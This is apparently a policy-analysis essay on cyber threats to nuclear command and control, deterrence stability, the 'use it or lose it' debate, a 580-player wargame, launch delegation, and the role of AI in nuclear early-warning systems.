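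North Korea might go to the brink of war because it believes that it cares more about the outcome and that its nuclear weapons will make Washington back down. The secret cyber operation meant as insurance would then make deterrence more likely to fail. *Cyber Deception versus Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), a later version of the argument, again identifies the United States and North Korea as a particularly worrying pair.

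They think deterrence is most likely to hold between two strong states, such as the United States and Russia, because each has a reasonable chance of detecting the other's intrusions and plenty of weapons in reserve. India and Pakistan are slightly less stable. Each has weaknesses that might tempt the other, but perhaps neither has the skill to exploit them. The United States and China are more dangerous than either pair, partly because China has a reasonable chance of detecting an intrusion, which could lead to coercion, pressure to use weapons before losing them, or a spiral of escalation.

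The article deduces this ranking from rough estimates of each country's abilities and does not test it against actual crises. Some of the estimates are also out of date. In 2016, by the article's count, North Korea had about a dozen bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them, but it has since tested intercontinental missiles. A larger and more varied force would be harder to disable, which should reduce the temptation to try.

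North Korea has also become more explicit about striking first. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) notes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the country's 2022 nuclear law threatens preemption if the government judges that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is coming. If North Korea detected an intrusion, it might therefore be among the countries most likely to respond with nuclear weapons.

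### CANOPY WING

Some evidence that a government would try this comes from the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a source in NATO, about a secret American program called CANOPY WING. They described ways to block Soviet communications immediately before an attack to prevent retaliation. They also described destroying command bunkers and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Warsaw Pact officials later said the program "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines."

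Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that the program was meant to support a preemptive strike. Temporarily blinding the Soviets would have achieved little by itself, because they would have recovered, expected an attack and changed the systems that the Americans had learned to disrupt. The United States would have had only one chance to use the program, and would have had to use it in a massive attack.

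The CANOPY WING documents, if genuine, are good evidence of American interest in disabling an enemy's nuclear command. They are weaker evidence of interest in hacking, because the program relied on electronic warfare and physical attack. Gartzke and Lindsay think it reasonable to assume that the United States has since added cyber operations, but that is an inference. The program is also an odd example of a secret advantage, since the other side found out about it.

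### How hard it would be

A successful intrusion would require extensive preparation. Lindsay says attackers would need long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the particular weapons, and rehearsals good enough to persuade commanders that the operation would work. They would also need to know how the system's operators would behave when parts of it failed. Stuxnet took years, and it targeted an enrichment plant, not the command system of a working arsenal. Even agencies like the NSA and CIA would find the job difficult.

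The attacker would have to keep its access hidden, and might lose it anyway. Once a war starts, the target switches its equipment to wartime settings, and bombs destroy some of the networks the attacker had studied. Lindsay expects a government would want other forces to fall back on if the operation failed, so he thinks other nuclear powers are the most likely attackers.

There are reasons not to dismiss the threat, however. According to an unclassified summary of a 2015 audit, "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain" in American NC3. Gartzke and Lindsay also argue that if a training tape or a faulty component could disrupt NORAD by accident, someone might be able to disrupt it on purpose. But operators caught those errors, and an attacker would need the errors to go unnoticed.

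Schneider's 2026 article is more useful on where a system might be weak. She argues that too much of the literature rests on guesses about what hackers can do, and that the layout of the network matters. A modern warning system has so many overlapping sensors that disabling a few would achieve little, and each type would require a separate operation to disable. A center that processes data from all of them is a more attractive target. She warns that moving military data to the cloud creates more such centers, even though it helps the system cope with losing individual sensors.

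Leaders issue orders from only a few places, which have few connections, so losing them could disable the whole system. Outsiders also have very little access to them. Schneider therefore judges them to be both the hardest cyber targets and the most dangerous vulnerabilities. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's argument fairly well, because the intrusion that would make a first strike most attractive is also the least likely to succeed.

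She worries more about corrupted data than about equipment that stops working. If operators discovered that some of their information was false, they might stop trusting all of it. Much of the damage would come from the victim's suspicion, unlike in Gartzke and Lindsay's worst case, where the intrusion stays hidden.

Schneider notes that radio links in NC3 often carry encrypted messages, so an attacker who wants to change those messages must break the encryption as well as reach the signal. She considers satellite links easier to attack than radio links to moving aircraft or submarines, because satellite transmissions can come from relatively fixed places. Cables are the most secure because an intruder needs physical access to them, although undersea cables are more exposed than those on a country's own soil.

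Governments keep the details of their nuclear command systems and hacking abilities secret, as Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge. The success of a particular intrusion depends on the exact equipment and on how its operators behave at the time, so outsiders can say that such an attack would be hard but cannot say how likely it is to succeed.

### Defenses that pull in different directions

Taheran summarizes Futter's advice as keeping nuclear systems "simple, secure, and separate." Gartzke and Lindsay also want to isolate the most critical systems, but they put more weight on backup links and varied equipment, so that one flaw does not affect everything. They add that a state should find a way to advertise that its forces would keep working after a cyberattack. Their advice partly conflicts with Futter's, because every additional link or type of equipment makes the system less simple.

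Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones has a drawback too. Schneider expects a centralized network that serves only nuclear forces to create the greatest incentive for a deliberate attack, because the attacker can be more confident about what it is hitting. Her most resilient design is also separate, but it has many small parts with many routes between them, and it is the most expensive and least efficient option. A government that separated its nuclear network to avoid the accidents Acton describes, but saved money by routing everything through a few centers, could make the network a better target for a planned first strike.

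Better detection would make a hidden intrusion less likely, but it would not remove the danger if the target could not repair what it found. Detection without repair moves the target from the top row of Gartzke and Lindsay's table to the middle one, where use-them-or-lose-them pressure becomes possible. Spending on detection therefore needs to go along with spending on backups that let leaders wait while engineers fix the problem.

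## Would leaders use nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them?

The claim that cyber threats to nuclear command push leaders to use their weapons before they lose them needs four premises:

1. A leader detects a threat to NC3.
2. The leader believes that nobody can repair the damage in time.
3. The leader therefore expects to lose the ability to retaliate.
4. The leader judges that using nuclear weapons early is better than waiting.

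An intrusion or fault in nuclear command and control often would not make leaders expect to lose their ability to retaliate. An intrusion that stays hidden puts no pressure on anyone, engineers might fix a fault within hours, and a country with submarines at sea and several ways to communicate with them would not expect to lose everything at once. Even if a small nuclear power did expect to lose its ability to retaliate, it would not follow that its leader should fire.

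### When striking first would pay

A calculation with invented numbers, not taken from the literature, shows why. Suppose a country would suffer losses of *A* if it struck first, because the enemy would retaliate with its surviving weapons, and losses of *B* if it were struck first. If the country waits, the enemy attacks with probability *q*, so the expected loss from waiting is *qB*. Striking first reduces the country's expected losses only if *q* is greater than *A*/*B*.

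If *A* is 80 and *B* is 100, the leader should strike only if an attack is more than 80 percent likely. News of an intrusion might raise *q* from 10 to 40 percent, but the expected loss would still be 40 from waiting and 80 from striking. If *A* were 30, the threshold would be 30 percent, and the same news would make striking first the better choice.

*A* is low only for a country that could destroy most of its enemy's weapons in one strike. No country can do that to the United States, which keeps missile submarines hidden at sea, though the United States might come closer to doing it to North Korea. By this calculation, the stronger country often has the better reason to strike early, even though it has less reason to fear losing its own weapons. Damage to NC3 may also raise *A* for the victim, because a country that cannot trust its communication links to carry an order to retaliate also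 cannot trust them to carry an order to strike first.

The sum compares only an all-out strike with doing nothing. A leader could also use one or two weapons to frighten the enemy, disperse missiles and bombers so that they are harder to hit, or give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. Each of these options has its own risks. The sum also leaves out what the leader might lose without a nuclear attack. For example, a dictator whose capital is about to fall may not care much about *A*.

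### The case against "use it or lose it"

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reach a similar conclusion without using algebra. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because a leader who fears a disarming strike can also negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or make nuclear threats. They argue that firing first is almost always worse, since it invites the attack the leader was trying to avoid. For example, they think an American bomber flight near North Korea is very unlikely to be the start of an attack, whereas a North Korean nuclear strike would create a much greater risk of a devastating American response.

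They extend the argument to limited strikes. One nuclear explosion frightens an enemy mostly because more could follow, and a country about to lose its remaining weapons cannot convincingly threaten further strikes. This is persuasive for a country down to its last few missiles, but less so for one that still has dozens and is losing them gradually, which is closer to the situation that worries Posen and Talmadge.

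Leaders may also have too little time to launch before an attack arrives. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometers per hour and detected 100 kilometers away would leave about six minutes to identify it, reach the leadership, decide and launch. The short warning time is a good reason to doubt that a single approaching aircraft would trigger a nuclear strike, but it matters less if a leader has already lost radars and command posts over a week of fighting.

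Kroenig and Massa rely most on historical episodes that did not lead to the escalation entanglement theory might predict. Soviet pilots secretly fought nuclear-capable American bombers during the Korean War, when Moscow could not have known what the planes carried. In 1999 India used nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 jets against Pakistani forces. In 1991 the United States and its allies destroyed much of Iraq's command system, and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

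These cases show that leaders do not panic whenever a dual-capable aircraft appears. They are much weaker evidence of how leaders would react to losing NC3. Iraq is the only case in which an attacker wrecked a command system, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa accept that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers in which to test the theory.

They also argue that dual-capable systems may help prevent nuclear war. An attacker has to find more targets before it can be confident of disarming its enemy, and it may avoid shared systems altogether for fear of the response. This second benefit is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case, because it exists only if attackers take entanglement theory seriously.

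### What survives the critique

The best reply is that two of the three mechanisms in Acton's theory do not involve a fear of losing one's own weapons. In one of them, misinterpreted warning, American officials see an attack on their satellites and wrongly conclude that the enemy is about to use nuclear weapons, so they believe *q* is high. If they put *q* at 0.9, striking first would be the better choice even with *A* at 80. Kroenig and Massa could still answer that the United States can absorb an attack and retaliate, so its president has no need to hurry. But that would be a dispute about how a president would respond to a warning, not mainly about "use it or lose it."

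Kroenig and Massa also dismiss the possibility of irrational decisions too quickly. They write that an irrational leader might launch for all sorts of reasons, "including because it is Tuesday." But people tend to make particular mistakes when they are frightened, short of time and badly informed, and attacks on sensors and communications would worsen all three conditions.

They do accept one part of the theory as plausible. A country that feels vulnerable may put its forces on alert or delegate launch authority, either of which could lead to an accident.

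### Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones that its agents had hidden in trucks inside Russia. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely losses at eleven bombers and one cargo plane. Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, but it did not respond to this attack with nuclear weapons.

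Within days, Massa wrote for the Atlantic Council that this was further evidence that analysts exaggerate the danger of conventional attacks on nuclear forces. He acknowledged that a country might use nuclear weapons to stop attacks that could destroy a large part of its arsenal.

The raid did not come close to that. *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the Russian fleet at 126 bombers, so Ukraine destroyed about 9 percent of it. Bombers are also the part of the arsenal that Russia needs least. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* estimates that they make up only about a tenth of Russia's strategic missiles and aircraft, and that Russia relies on submarines and mobile missiles to retaliate. Russia had been using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine,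 so it could easily see why Ukraine wanted to destroy them. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up the raid.

Russia therefore had little reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate, so the raid is a weak test of what a country would do if it did have that fear. The raid is better evidence against the idea that any attack on nuclear forces automatically causes nuclear war. It also counts against Kroenig and Massa's hope that entanglement deters attackers, since the bombers' nuclear role did not protect them.

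### A wargame with 580 players

A wargame comes closer to a direct test. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the decisions of 580 players in 115 teams, who played at places including the Naval War College and Stanford, and in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State," a nuclear power with an equally strong nuclear neighbor, "Other State."

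In the milder crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declares that it now rules the region, and says it will defend the region by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the more severe crisis, Other State invades Our State and readies its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an "exploit," a way into Other State's NC3 that had "a high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned from intelligence reports that Other State had the same ability against them. Some teams had the exploit and also received these reports, and some had neither.

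| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis.

The teams with only a vulnerability matter most for the use-them-or-lose-them argument. In the severe crisis, they knew that the enemy might strike first and could probably stop them from retaliating, and they had no clear way to fix the problem. None of them used nuclear weapons, and they were the least likely to go on alert. About half of the players in these teams said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work, and the same doubt makes striking first less attractive when NC3 is damaged.

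Having an exploit had the opposite effect. In the severe crisis, 82 percent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of those that also had a vulnerability. Players often saw the exploit as covert and less likely than bombing to cause escalation. Of the 43 teams whose written plans discussed counterforce, 39 relied on a cyberattack against NC3, and 19 of those also planned attacks by other means. One team with an exploit planned to disable Other State's NC3 and then threaten it with a nuclear attack unless it withdrew within three hours.

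Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. Their explanation is only partly fair, since they had told the players that the exploit would probably work. The teams that had no exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence, because a little over 30 percent of them still included one in their plans for the severe crisis.

Only 9 percent of teams, ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis, so the difference between 21 and 11 percent could easily be chance. The contrast between teams with an exploit and teams without one is more convincing, especially since it also appears in the figures for nuclear alerts.

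### What the game can and cannot show

Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, the game can show how an exploit or a vulnerability changed what these players did, and the written plans and surveys give some idea of why. But the game cannot be used to estimate how likely a president would be to use nuclear weapons. Nobody played the enemy, so no team had to cope with a response, and the two countries were equally strong, unlike the United States and North Korea. The game also could not test Gartzke and Lindsay's worst case, since every team with a vulnerability knew about it.

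Most of the players were not national leaders. This matters somewhat less if, as Schneider says in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, cyber experts and nuclear experts play crises very similarly, apart from the details. She has also found that people react less violently to cyberattacks than to physical ones. She guesses that this is because the effects are virtual and take time to trace, which gives players some emotional distance. If she is right, the game may understate how strongly leaders would react if bombs were destroying their radars.

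### Delegating the decision

Many vulnerable teams protected their ability to retaliate in another way, by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch or by planning to automate the launch. One team, which also had an exploit, told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on NC3, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. Under that order, a commander who mistook a malfunction for a cyberattack might start a nuclear war.

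Governments have made similar choices. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand." Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

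A government might also want automation to make its nuclear threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and the public about a fictional Russian threat during an invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence that an automated nuclear threat was more credible or effective than one that left the decision to people, but the results varied among their surveys.

Delegating launch authority reduces the pressure on a leader to fire early, because an attack on the leadership would no longer prevent retaliation. But it also makes an accident or unauthorized launch more likely. These are more plausible dangers from NC3 vulnerability than a deliberate first strike by the vulnerable country, and both the wargame players and real governments have chosen to accept them.

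### How the shape of a network matters

Schneider argued in 2026 that the kind of nuclear use to worry about depends on whether a country's networks rely on a few large hubs or on many small parts with many routes between them, and on whether nuclear and conventional forces share those networks.

| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small parts, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
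| Separate | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

A separate network with only a few hubs gives an attacker a reason to strike first deliberately, much as the exploit did in the wargame. Shared hubs make the incidental attacks that Acton describes more likely. In a dense shared network, no single loss matters much, but the system is so complicated that its owner may not foresee the effects of an attack or a fault.

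The table gives hypotheses, which Schneider does not test against a set of real crises. A country may also fit more than one cell, for example if its many warning sensors all send their data to a few processing centers.

Schneider considers attacks that corrupt data the most dangerous and the most likely. If weapons are on alert, operators who no longer trust their information may have little time to work out what is true. This argument is weakest in its step from distrust to nuclear use. Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, and players in the 2023 game held back when they doubted their own systems. Lost trust is probably most dangerous where a government has already delegated launch authority.

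### AI in the warning system

Schneider expects artificial intelligence to help in some ways, because software that combines data from many sensors can discard readings that do not fit and maintain a usable picture when some sensors fail. But operators may not understand how the software reached its conclusions, so a small manipulation of the data could make them doubt all of its output.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives examples of how AI could reduce false alarms. In 2024, the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. AI might also detect when a faulty sensor has caused a warning. But determining whether a launch is an attack is harder than identifying the launch, because it may require political and military context that the software lacks.

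There is some disagreement about how quickly this is happening. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work, although it is still working on AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from hackers. They welcome China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

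In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative is more worried. It argues that human control may not mean much if a leader relies on an AI assessment, or if AI speeds up events so much that people cannot keep up without it. Its evidence comes largely from intelligence and targeting in conventional wars, and it gives few details about AI inside nuclear systems.

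The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent checks for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized nuclear use. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly worked as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. The organization doubts that either assumption will hold for AI. A review should also examine who can launch weapons when communications fail, because an officer with that authority and a false picture of events may have nobody to check with.
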